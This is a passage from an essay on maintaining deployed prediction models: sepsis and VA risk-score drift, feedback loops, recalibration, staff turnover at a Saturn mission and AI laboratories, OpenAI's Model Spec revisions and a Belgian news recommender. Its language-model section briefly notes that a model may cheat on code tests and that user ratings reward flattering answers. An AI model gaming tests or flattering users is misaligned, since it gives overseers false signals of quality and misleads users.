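| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revision was clearly an improvement, though the study can't separate the effects of the new method, the new definition and the local training. The study may also overstate version 2's performance somewhat, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not rise after the switch.

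Hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would also have to check between 21 and 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1 and so did not benefit from the revision.

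### Longer records from 2025 and 2026

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, found little gradual decay in the Care Assessment Needs score, which the VA uses to estimate a veteran's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. The study recalculated the score with its original coefficients for more than five million veterans a year. No measure of performance changed significantly from 2016 to 2018, but between 2016 and 2020 the share of flagged veterans who died or entered hospital fell from about 18% to 14%.

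The AUROC was stable throughout, and a short calculation reconciles the two findings. The VA ranks veterans by risk and treats the top tenth as high-risk, so

$$\text{share of flagged veterans with the event} = \frac{\text{share of events caught} \times \text{event rate}}{\text{share of veterans flagged}}$$

The model caught about 48% of events in both years. The event rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, at least partly because the pandemic changed how people used hospitals. The formula gives roughly $0.48 \times 3.76 / 10 = 18\%$ for the first year and $0.48 \times 2.97 / 10 = 14\%$ for the last, so the lower event rate explains nearly all of the decline. This fits Kolla and colleagues' finding that refitting the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

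The decline still had consequences. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. This share barely moved between 2018 and 2020, from 2.9% to 2.8%, even though the group receiving care was changing. The proportion of these recipients who neither died nor entered hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

Two simulations from 2026 concern emergency departments, where managers want to know how many beds they will need. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the following six years. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 over those years, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from almost zero to more than seven, mostly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised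 the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates was 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 with weekly retraining.

These are favourable conditions for retraining, because a department learns within hours whether it admitted a patient, and predictions in a simulation on past records cannot affect anyone's care.

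### When a warning prevents the event it predicts

Doctors act on a model's predictions, and their decisions can change the outcomes it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "outcome feedback loop" for cases where these changed outcomes enter the model's later training data. If a warning leads doctors to prevent the predicted outcome, the warning looks like a false alarm in that data.

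In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, the model flags 100, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff give all 100 the extra treatment, which prevents 30 of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on the model | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate (of 100) | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who deteriorate (of 900) | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 10% |
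| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 80% | 50% |

The model has prevented 30 deteriorations, and its measured accuracy has fallen sharply. An engineer who sees only the right-hand column might conclude that the model has drifted and retrain it on the new data. The retrained model estimates a 10% risk for patients of this kind. If the hospital sends alerts at 20%, these patients no longer trigger alerts or get the extra treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate in the next year. Retraining on that year's data would restore the alerts, and the hospital could keep alternating between a model that works and one that doesn't.

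In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published model. They left the model unchanged and varied how often doctors acted on its warnings and how well the treatment worked. As both increased, the measured AUROC fell significantly. They warn that hospitals may respond by updating or abandoning effective models, harming patients.

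Their proposed correction estimates what would have happened without the model. Let $P(A)$ be the share of patients flagged, $P(D \mid A)$ the observed event rate among them, and $C$ the change that the model caused in the event rate of all patients. The share of flagged patients who would have had the event without the model is then

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)}$$

In the example, events fell from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients, so $C = -0.03$ and the formula gives $0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40$, the true figure. $C$ is hard to find because nobody observes the hospital without the model. Ansari and colleagues derive it from the treatment's effect and from how much more often doctors give the treatment than before. This requires data on every important factor that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, and nobody can verify that the data are complete. Adding treatment to the model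 as an input may make things worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

A more direct solution is to withhold the score for some randomly chosen patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it, because a model fitted to ordinary post-release data estimates the risk of patients whose doctors have already seen the old score. But if the score helps, the patients without it receive worse care. The case for withholding it is strongest when doctors don't yet know whether the model works, and weakens as they come to rely on it.

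Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses models that stay accurate after release and still leave patients worse off. For example, a model might predict which patients will die soon even with aggressive treatment. If doctors withhold the treatment from those patients, more of them die, and the model appears to have been right. Accuracy after release, whether good or falling, is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks what doctors did in response to the predictions.

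### Leaving alone, recalibrating, retraining and retiring

The mildest change is recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs and leaves its ranking of patients as it was. The simplest version shifts every predicted risk $p$ by the same amount $a$ on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the three groups in the first example, setting $a = -0.8$ changes the predictions from 2%, 10% and 30% to about 0.9%, 4.8% and 16%. The observed rates in year 5 were 1%, 5% and 15%, so adjusting $a$ alone removes most of the error. A hospital needs far fewer patients to estimate this one number than to refit the whole model.

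Retraining, or refitting, can correct more than recalibration can, such as a risk factor that no longer predicts the outcome, but it can also go wrong in more ways. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy beat leaving the model alone, but that refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang also found recalibration more reliable than refitting when they had few recent outcomes and the error was similar across all risk levels. Routine updates could make the score's predictions more variable.

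Leaving a model alone is sometimes best. In one scenario of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate stayed constant, so there was nothing to correct. The updated models were less well calibrated than the unchanged model, presumably because each update fitted some of the noise in the latest data. The unchanged model did worse once the event rate began to change.

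Retraining can also make a model worse when its own predictions have affected the patient records it learns from. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false alarms even while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was safer than updating on recent data alone, probably because the older records include patients whom the model had not yet influenced. But older records also reflect outdated medical practice, so a hospital has to weigh that problem against the model's influence on recent data.

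All this favours updating a model when evidence shows a need, rather than on a fixed schedule. Davis and colleagues recommended that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift, and later tried this with a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, their monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years, and the updated model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year. The right remedy also depends on how people use the score. Recalibration would not change the VA's list of high-risk veterans, because it preserves the ranking and so leaves the same people in the top tenth. The VA would instead have to flag fewer people or find a model that ranks them better.

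Retiring a model makes sense when it ranks patients poorly, as the first Epic model did at Michigan, or when staff can no longer use its alerts. Pausing it is less disruptive and easier to reverse. Hospitals should first rule out the possibility that the model looks inaccurate only because staff acted on its alerts and prevented the outcomes it predicted. Regulation also limits the choice, since the FDA's rules on updates may cover a change to a medical model.

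### From risk scores to language models

A language model's inputs drift faster than those of a hospital prediction model. New users arrive, companies connect new tools, and people find new tasks. A fixed set of test questions can't detect these changes. Developers would have to keep adding samples of recent use, much as Ma and colleagues advise model owners to reserve a current sample for checks.

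The arithmetic of the VA's list also applies to misuse filters. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, about 48% of flagged requests are harmful. If the product attracts more ordinary users and the rate falls to one in 1,000, that share drops to about 8%, even though the filter's error rates haven't changed. Staff who see mostly false alarms may then loosen the filter, which would let more harmful requests through even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

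Attackers also make this drift worse than any in the hospital data. Viruses evolve, but not in response to which symptoms a sepsis model misses. People who want a chatbot to help with something harmful search for its weaknesses and tell each other what works, so new inputs concentrate where the model is weakest.

Feedback takes a different form in models that answer requests. If a model reliably refuses a request, people stop making it or disguise it, so it becomes rare in the logs. A developer who builds the next training set from those logs may include few examples of it, and the next model may handle it worse. An agent's saved notes also create a feedback loop when the agent reads them in later sessions.

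The biggest difference between hospital prediction models and chatbots is that chatbot developers rarely learn the outcomes. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a company whose chatbot explains a contract to a tenant will probably never learn whether the explanation was right or whether the tenant lost money because of it. Code is one exception because it can be tested, though a model may cheat on the tests. For most answers, developers have to rely on users' ratings or on graders who apply a written standard. Ratings reward answers that people like, including flattering ones. Graders are more consistent, but their verdicts could have the same flaw as Epic's billing codes, which were easy to collect but didn't measure what doctors needed to know.

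## Staff turnover: the software of a Saturn mission and the AI laboratories

Chatbot developers seldom learn how their models' answers turned out, so they depend more than hospitals do on people who remember what the system was supposed to do and why. Some of the closest observations of what happens when such people change jobs come from a mission to Saturn.

*Convivial Decay* (Cohn, 2016) describes the engineers who operated a spacecraft orbiting Saturn. Cohn does not name the mission, which launched in 1997 and arrived in 2004. She spent nine months at the southern California laboratory that ran it, usually three or four days a week. She interviewed 30 people, sat in on about 200 meetings and followed one set of planned observations from team to team. When she noticed how much the mission's age mattered, she also began asking long-serving engineers about their career histories.

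The mission was then entering its last phase. NASA had extended it to 2017 on a smaller budget, expecting a "well-oiled" operation to do the same work for less. Many staff were moving to other missions.

### Hundreds of small scripts

The laboratory kept an inventory of its mission-critical software. Engineers had also written small programs for their own convenience, such as one that watched for a new file and sent an email when it arrived. They called this unofficial group Category D, and in theory they could do without it. By the time Cohn visited, there were hundreds of these programs, most of them undocumented. The lead engineer for the ground software, whom Cohn calls Sarah, explained that the system's design was 15 years old and its main programs were hard to alter, so people kept adding scripts around them.

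Sarah was about to retire, and no one would replace her. She asked each team to list its scripts, and before the meeting where they would report back, she moved a single file from an old file-sharing system to a new one. At the meeting she asked whose work the move had affected. Everyone raised a hand, and people gasped, because the teams had thought their tools were largely separate.

*Software Maintenance as Materialization of Common Knowledge*, a study of how programmers hand code on, distinguishes mutual knowledge, where several people each know a fact, from common knowledge, where they also know that the others know it. This distinction helps explain the gasp. Each team could see that its own work depended on the file. After the show of hands, they all knew that every team's work did, and they could plan accordingly.

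The test took little effort and was easy to reverse, and it revealed connections that no inventory listed. It is weaker evidence of how closely the rest of the software was connected, since Sarah may have picked a file she expected to matter. An AI company could try something similar by removing one instruction from an internal copy of its system prompt and asking every team what changed. But people would report only what they noticed, and they could all overlook a missing warning about a rare drug interaction.

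### Planned decline

Staff disagreed about how the budget cuts would affect software. Some expected programs to take over the work of people who left. Others expected more manual work, because when a script broke after its author had left, someone would have to do the job by hand again. Sarah told Cohn that the mission would end up with more software than it could afford to maintain, and that repairs would take longer.

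Her team also gave up some of its safeguards. It had kept development servers separate from those in daily operation, so that an unfinished change could not interfere with live work, and it had restricted who could reach which machine. Now everyone would have access to everything, an arrangement one developer called "the wild west", and they would have to avoid accidents by talking to each other. When colleagues looked for a configuration that would still prevent breakages, Sarah told them that "it should break". If a tool failed and stayed broken, its users would gradually stop relying on something nobody could maintain.

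Cohn calls this repair-into-decay. The engineers still fixed things because they wanted the mission to reach 2017, but they no longer tried to restore its earlier performance or build something better. They accepted slower recovery from faults and fewer scientific observations, and chose where to take those losses. Henke and Sims divide repair into maintenance and transformation, and repair-into-decay adds a third kind. It seems a sensible way to treat a model with a retirement date.

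Without such a date, the same cuts would be neglect. The mission also had advantages over a chatbot company because its engineers knew all the users of their software, and users usually notice when a script breaks. A chatbot that has lost a safeguard keeps answering, so the loss can go unnoticed.

### What designers and operators each know

*Lifetime Issues* (Cohn, 2017), a second article about the mission, describes a dispute over an instrument that kept short-circuiting. The engineers had to decide whether switching it back on would endanger the whole spacecraft. One theory came from an engineer who had helped design and assemble the craft in the 1990s and knew its wiring and specifications. A competing theory came from an operator who had learned how the craft behaved by working with it for years in flight.

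People at the laboratory liked to say that the designers of a spacecraft never fly it. By 2001, when the mission began its first observations on the way to Saturn, much of its staff had changed. But the lead engineer, Julie W., had tested the craft on the ground and stayed to run it. She told Cohn that the laboratory did not particularly value operations as a career.

Operators had learned things that the designers never knew and that no original document could have contained. The spacecraft turned using spinning reaction wheels, and the manufacturer had guaranteed their lifetime based on tests at high speed. While the spacecraft was in orbit, the engineers came to suspect that long periods at speeds close to zero were damaging the wheels because the lubricant clumped. A company that interviews only a model's developers before they leave may similarly miss what its support and monitoring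 staff have learned from a year of complaints.

After an unexpected event, the mission's engineers asked whether they had forgotten something or discovered something. The question is useful because forgetting calls for better records and discovery calls for new tests. Cohn thinks the distinction fails for faults that come with age. In one case, a cosmic ray changed a single bit in a file on its way to the spacecraft. The spacecraft then stopped its scientific work and waited for instructions. The engineers already knew about cosmic rays, but over so many years an unlikely event had become likely. The interruption led an engineer whom Cohn calls Gwen to write down more of her knowledge and begin handing over to a younger colleague.

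Cohn's account describes one case. In the second article she combined some engineers into composite characters to keep them anonymous, and lightly fictionalised some events to leave out technical detail. Her account is good evidence of how knowledge can go missing, but not of how often this happens or how much harm it does.

### Naur's argument that a program lives in its programmers

Gwen's decision to write things down assumes that writing captures what matters, but the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought it captures only part of it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their theory, and that code and documents are secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions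 about it.

Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The additions would have worked but ruined the design's simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later maintained the new compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

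Naur names three abilities that programmers have and documents can't fully supply:

- They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why the program leaves other things out.
- They can justify why each part is as it is. A written justification may cite a design rule, but somebody had to judge that the rule applied.
- They can see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

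Naur's argument depends mostly on the third. He holds that people recognise such resemblances as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could write out. If so, better documentation would narrow the gap between an author and a successor but never close it. Newcomers would have to learn by working alongside people who already have the theory, much as they would learn an instrument.

On this view, a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

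That is too strong. Parnas's student got the program running again with only the code, after its author had left the country. Naur could answer that the student had built a new theory, which he warns may differ from the author's. But then the claim is hard to refute, because any successful revival can count as a new theory. His evidence also consists of a few cases that he knew personally or heard about. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that even good documents leave out part of what a successor needs, and that the successor may not know which part.

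Naur's account fits neural networks awkwardly, because even their developers have no such understanding of the weights. Their understanding is of the training instead, including which data they tried and dropped, which test gives misleading scores, and which odd-looking step prevents a problem they once had. Much of this knowledge concerns failed attempts, which people have little reason to document.

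### What happens to software when developers leave

If Naur is right, departures should damage software. Mockus (2010) tested this on a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. Aranda (2011) reports in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* that parts of the software that had recently lost developers were more likely to have defects that customers noticed. Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. The code's technical complexity mattered most, but measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults.

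The result did not hold at another company. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser. After they adjusted for the number of developers who shared each part of the code, they found, unexpectedly, that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. One difference is that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing and laying people off at the time of Mockus's study, while Chrome's team was growing fast. A developer who leaves a growing team probably has colleagues to take over, and may have time to brief them.

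*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) examined five open-source projects: Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, jQuery and Rails. In any two consecutive half-years, at least 80% of developers were newcomers or leavers. Modules where newcomers had written more code needed more bug fixes relative to their size, and this correlation was statistically significant in three of the five projects. The amount of code leavers had written had no significant correlation with bug fixes relative to size in any project.

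Foucault and colleagues conclude that newcomers' activity harms quality, but the activity of developers who stayed also correlated with bug fixes, significantly in four projects. Busy modules may simply have more bugs, whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate these effects statistically and could not.

Together, the three studies do not support a general rule that departures make software worse. They are also an imperfect test of Naur's view that a program dies when its whole team breaks up. If one of six people who understand a module leaves, the other five still have the theory.

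Rigby and colleagues came closer to measuring the loss of whole teams. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), counted a file as abandoned once people who had left were responsible for at least 90% of its lines, and then borrowed methods from finance to ask how bad a bad quarter could be. Let $L$ be the number of files abandoned in a quarter and $q_{95}$ the level that $L$ reaches or exceeds in only 5% of quarters. The expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst quarters:

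$$\text{ES} = E[\,L \mid L \ge q_{95}\,]$$

At Avaya it was 797 files, 3.8 times the average loss of 209. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the basis of Chrome. The table gives a selection.

| Project | Average files abandoned per quarter | Expected shortfall | Ratio |
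|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya | 209 | 797 | 3.8 |
| Chromium | 268 | 700 | 2.6 |
| Linux | 297 | 1,218 | 4.1 |
| Kodi (media player) | 134 | 1,069 | 8.0 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Apereo CAS (login service) | 9 | 103 | 11.4 |

The exact ratios are not very reliable. The Avaya data cover eight quarters, and 5% of eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so the expected shortfall depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted. The general pattern, that losses are usually small but occasionally very large, is more reliable because it appears in most of the projects. An organisation that plans for its average turnover will be unprepared for a quarter in which a whole group leaves.

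In seven of Nassif and Robillard's eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. This may be harmless if nobody needs to change them. The measure also overstates the loss, because it ignores people who know a file without having edited it, such as reviewers. And because it counts files rather than faults, evidence is still missing for the most important link, from a large loss of knowledge to later failures.

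Somewhat reassuringly, Rigby and colleagues found that 81% of the developers who adopted abandoned files at Avaya, and 54% at Chrome, had at least a year's experience (quoted in Wilson, 2021, *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*). They could name the right successor in advance 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and estimated that having successors reduces the expected loss by as much as 15%. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing code reviewers partly for what they would learn, so that knowledge spreads earlier. Naur would probably approve, since reviewers discuss real changes with people who understand the code.

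### Departures from AI laboratories

OpenAI's staff losses are among the best documented. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved other members elsewhere. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned that month.

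Most of these groups worked on future systems or on policy, so closing them probably had little immediate effect on chatbots already in use. Two other changes involved staff who worked directly on ChatGPT's behavior. In September 2025 OpenAI merged its Model Behavior team into the larger group that trains models after their initial training. The team had about 14 researchers, who shaped ChatGPT's personality and worked on its tendency to flatter. Its founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project. Around the end of that year Andrea Vallone, who had led work on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, left OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

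The effect of staff turnover on deployed models is unknown. A resignation doesn't change a model's weights, so any damage would come later, when successors retrain the model, edit its prompt or try to diagnose a fault. If a chatbot became more flattering six months after a reorganisation, the cause might be the loss of staff, new training data, a new standard or different users. Outside researchers can't separate these causes because they lack the company's records of who worked on which part of the training, and results from the same behavioural tests run before and after the reorganisation.

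OpenAI has been growing quickly, which makes it more like Chrome than Avaya in the turnover studies, so the average departure may do little harm. The closure of a small specialised team is closer to the rare large losses that Rigby and colleagues describe. Even then, it matters where the people go. DX's *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* points out that the "bus factor", the usual way of thinking about this risk, assumes that people vanish suddenly and completely. But Jang's former colleagues could still ask her questions after she changed projects. The merger may even have helped by putting people who knew how the model should behave next to people who trained it.

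For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and concluded that remedies have to fit the circumstances in which knowledge is lost. Outsiders would learn more from similar interviews at AI laboratories than from another list of resignations.

### The Model Spec as a substitute for memory

A written standard can preserve part of what departing staff know. OpenAI's Model Spec is a good test because it is public and has changed a great deal. The original 2024 version contained broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours. Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults, among them "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 version set out a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come before a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions come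 before a user's. It also had a section on formatting and one on conversational style, which OpenAI described as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". By then, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the company had begun to measure how well its models followed the document.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what they mean:

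- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what people want and helping them pursue it, under an updated chain of command.
- **Harm minimisation:** respecting firm safety limits and taking foreseeable consequences into account.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
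- **Care:** attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

The revision added guidance on how a model should use context such as earlier conversations and memories, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions "don't explicitly address" a situation. Mowshowitz had criticized the 2025 version on related grounds in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, predicting that a purely rule-based approach would fail as models became more capable.

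The Saturn mission had a similar experience with rules. Its engineers had built limits into the scientists' planning software to protect the spacecraft, but the scientists worked around them. When a rule limited the length of an observation, they split a long one into several short ones. For the failing reaction wheels, the engineers instead used written guidelines to ask the scientists to consider the whole system, and eventually the teams completed a planning round without losing any observations. Cohn found no single cause for the improvement. Some engineers thought the scientists had grown more receptive to the guidelines. Another theory was that earlier planning had been unusually hard because a change in the spacecraft's orbit had put more strain on the system, in which case the guidelines deserve less credit.

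A company needs to know what a detailed rule was for, whether it keeps the rule or retires it. For example, the 2024 default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" may have been written to keep answers from hitting a technical limit and breaking off mid-sentence. In that case, it becomes unnecessary once the limit is high enough. But if it was meant to save readers' time, it is as relevant as ever. A successor who has only the wording can't tell which reason applies, or whether the rule is safe to delete.

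A missing reason also makes it harder to decide which cases a rule covers. "Don't try to change anyone's mind" could be a rule against manipulation, or a way to keep a company out of political arguments. Under either reading, the model should probably correct a user who is convinced that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, but someone who applied the rule literally might train it not to. As in Naur's point about resemblance, the people who wrote the rule could say at once whether the new case was the kind they had meant.

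When the staff who understood a standard have left, explanations and worked examples are the best written substitute for asking them. Newsroom America reports that the 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains existing principles more clearly, but its examples may be weaker. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Weak examples matter more when detailed rules are removed, because trainers and graders then have to work out what a word such as "care" requires. A shorter standard leaves fewer obsolete rules behind, but it relies more on its interpreters, who may leave.

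### Auditing an old model against a new standard

A new standard can make a model noncompliant as soon as it takes effect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). The models had not regressed, since nobody had changed them. Some revisions should make no difference to an audit, such as calling the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

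A changing standard can confuse a comparison between models. In an invented example, graders judge two models on the same 100 conversations, once under each version of the standard, and count the acceptable answers.

| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95 | 88 |
| New model | 90 | 93 |

If the company tests each model only against the standard of its day, the score falls from 95 to 93 and the new model looks slightly worse. Let $P(M, S)$ be the score of model $M$ under standard $S$. The change then splits into two parts:

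$$P(M_1,S_1) - P(M_0,S_0) = \underbrace{P(M_0,S_1) - P(M_0,S_0)}_{\text{new standard: } -7} + \underbrace{P(M_1,S_1) - P(M_0,S_1)}_{\text{new model: } +5}$$

The new model is an improvement by the new standard but does five points worse under the old one, so the old standard is still worth applying. Some of the failures under the old standard will be changes that the company wanted, but others may be regressions that the new standard doesn't cover. Somebody has to read the conversations to tell which are which.

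If 20 of the 100 conversations tested formatting guidance that has since been retired, the new standard may no longer include criteria for judging them. The auditors could drop those conversations and score the model out of 80, or judge them under "care", reasoning that a confusing layout makes an answer less reliable. These choices can give the same model different scores, so the audit report should state which one the auditors made.

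The standard in force at release is the right test of whether the developers built what they promised, while the current one is the better guide to whether the company should keep offering the model. A company that reports results only against the current standard could hide a decline by rewriting the standard to match what its model already does. OpenAI published the October text at a dated web address, a practice that lets outsiders compare versions and notice such rewriting. But the wording doesn't show how OpenAI's graders used to decide borderline cases. An auditor who wants to know that needs a set of those cases with the verdicts and the reasons, and the graders have to write down their reasons before they leave.

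## Patches in place of redesign: a Belgian broadcaster's news recommender

A team can lack knowledge because the people who have it left, or because they never joined the project. The second happened at RTBF, the public broadcaster for Belgium's French-speaking community, when it built a system to recommend articles on its news website. Its editors knew far more about choosing news than the developers did, but they largely stayed out of the project.

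Carillon (2025), in *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box*, followed the recommender from May 2022 to June 2023. He spent one or two days a week at RTBF as a "right-hand man" to the director of data management, whose department was building the recommender. He collected about 900 pages of internal documents and recorded six hours of interviews, but he could not attend Executive Committee meetings or the director's private talks with the chief executive.

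### How the system chose articles

The recommender relied on the similarity between articles and on data about each user. A simplified formula, which is not RTBF's own, scores an article $a$ for a user $u$ who has opened an article $c$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,S(a,c) + \beta\,U(a,u)$$

Here $S$ measures how similar the two articles are, $U$ measures how well $a$ fits what the user has read before, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. The formula doesn't include the article's age or whether its subject is suitable for a list of suggestions, both of which an editor would routinely consider.

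Under the original plan, technical staff would turn the editors' expertise into rules. But the editors' representatives were sceptical from the start and agreed only to a compromise: the recommendations would go at the bottom of the homepage and move higher if they did well. Editors then gradually stopped taking part. People on the project told Carillon that some editors opposed it, some had no time, and some felt they had no standing to contribute. The recommender also depended on editors tagging articles with metadata, such as topic labels, which they saw as a chore. Around the launch, a trade union hung a cartoon in the corridors showing the chief executive introducing a robot as his successor.

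### Four breakdowns

| Breakdown | Repair | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The system crashed because staff had missed a software update | They applied the update | 2 days |
| It recommended outdated articles | They built a "timeliness" algorithm, labelled articles by hand to train it, and set up a committee | 3 months |
| It crashed after someone accidentally deleted part of the code for an interface between programs | They rebuilt the code from technical documentation | 5 days |
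| It made inappropriate recommendations beside reports of a journalist's suicide | They switched it off for a time, then added exclusion rules, a decision tree and a "non-recommendable" flag | 2 months |

The two crashes were easy to diagnose, and everyone could agree when the system was working again. The other two repairs took months because staff first had to work out what a good recommendation was. The recovery of the lost code was also a modest success for the kind of written record that Naur distrusted.

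A few weeks after launch, editors and website staff began complaining to the data team that the algorithm was "broken" because it recommended outdated articles. RTBF publishes many articles that soon lose their value, such as sports results and weather forecasts, and the recommender kept suggesting them. It also recommended news of the launch of the government's COVID-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. This is concept drift on a small scale, because the article hadn't changed but recommending it was no longer right. Much of this drift is predictable, since an editor can usually guess on the day of publication how long an article will stay useful.

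The data team therefore developed a second algorithm to estimate each article's lifespan. Staff labelled a representative sample of articles as relevant for 24 hours, 48 hours, 15 days or three months, or as cyclical or timeless, and the algorithm learned to apply these labels to the rest. The labelling was supposed to bring the editors back into the project, but support staff did most of it, so the algorithm learned a form of news judgement mainly from people who were not news editors. This might matter for a political interview, though hardly for a weather forecast. The director also created an Editorial Algorithm Committee, where technical managers met managers responsible for content.

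The more serious failure came a few months later, after RTBF had published a series of articles about a journalist who died by suicide at its headquarters. With these articles, the recommender suggested only pieces about employee well-being and workplace abuse. The combination seemed to imply that RTBF was responsible for the death. The recommender had worked as designed, since the suggested pieces were current and covered similar subjects.

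This prompted editors to raise their concerns openly in the committee. One described a reader who opens a few articles about the MR, a Belgian political party, and then gets more and more of them. During an election this could look like bias from RTBF, which has a duty to be neutral. Editors and technical staff then worked through concrete cases and agreed on new rules, one of which stopped articles on sensitive topics from triggering recommendations. The decision tree checked every article against set criteria before the system could recommend it. The flag let editors exclude an article in their publishing tool when they published it.

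With these repairs, the simplified formula becomes

$$\text{score}(a) = h(c)\,g(a)\,t(a)\,\big[\alpha\,S(a,c) + \beta\,U(a,u)\big]$$

Each new factor is 0 or 1. The factor $t(a)$ is 0 if the article is out of date, $h(c)$ is 0 if the article the reader opened is on a sensitive topic, and $g(a)$ is 0 if $a$ fails the checks or an editor has flagged it. The part in brackets is unchanged.

The advantage of these patches over many software fixes is that each can only remove recommendations, so a new one cannot bring back an article that an older one excluded. But if editors flag every article on a painful subject, fewer readers will come across reporting that a public broadcaster ought to provide.

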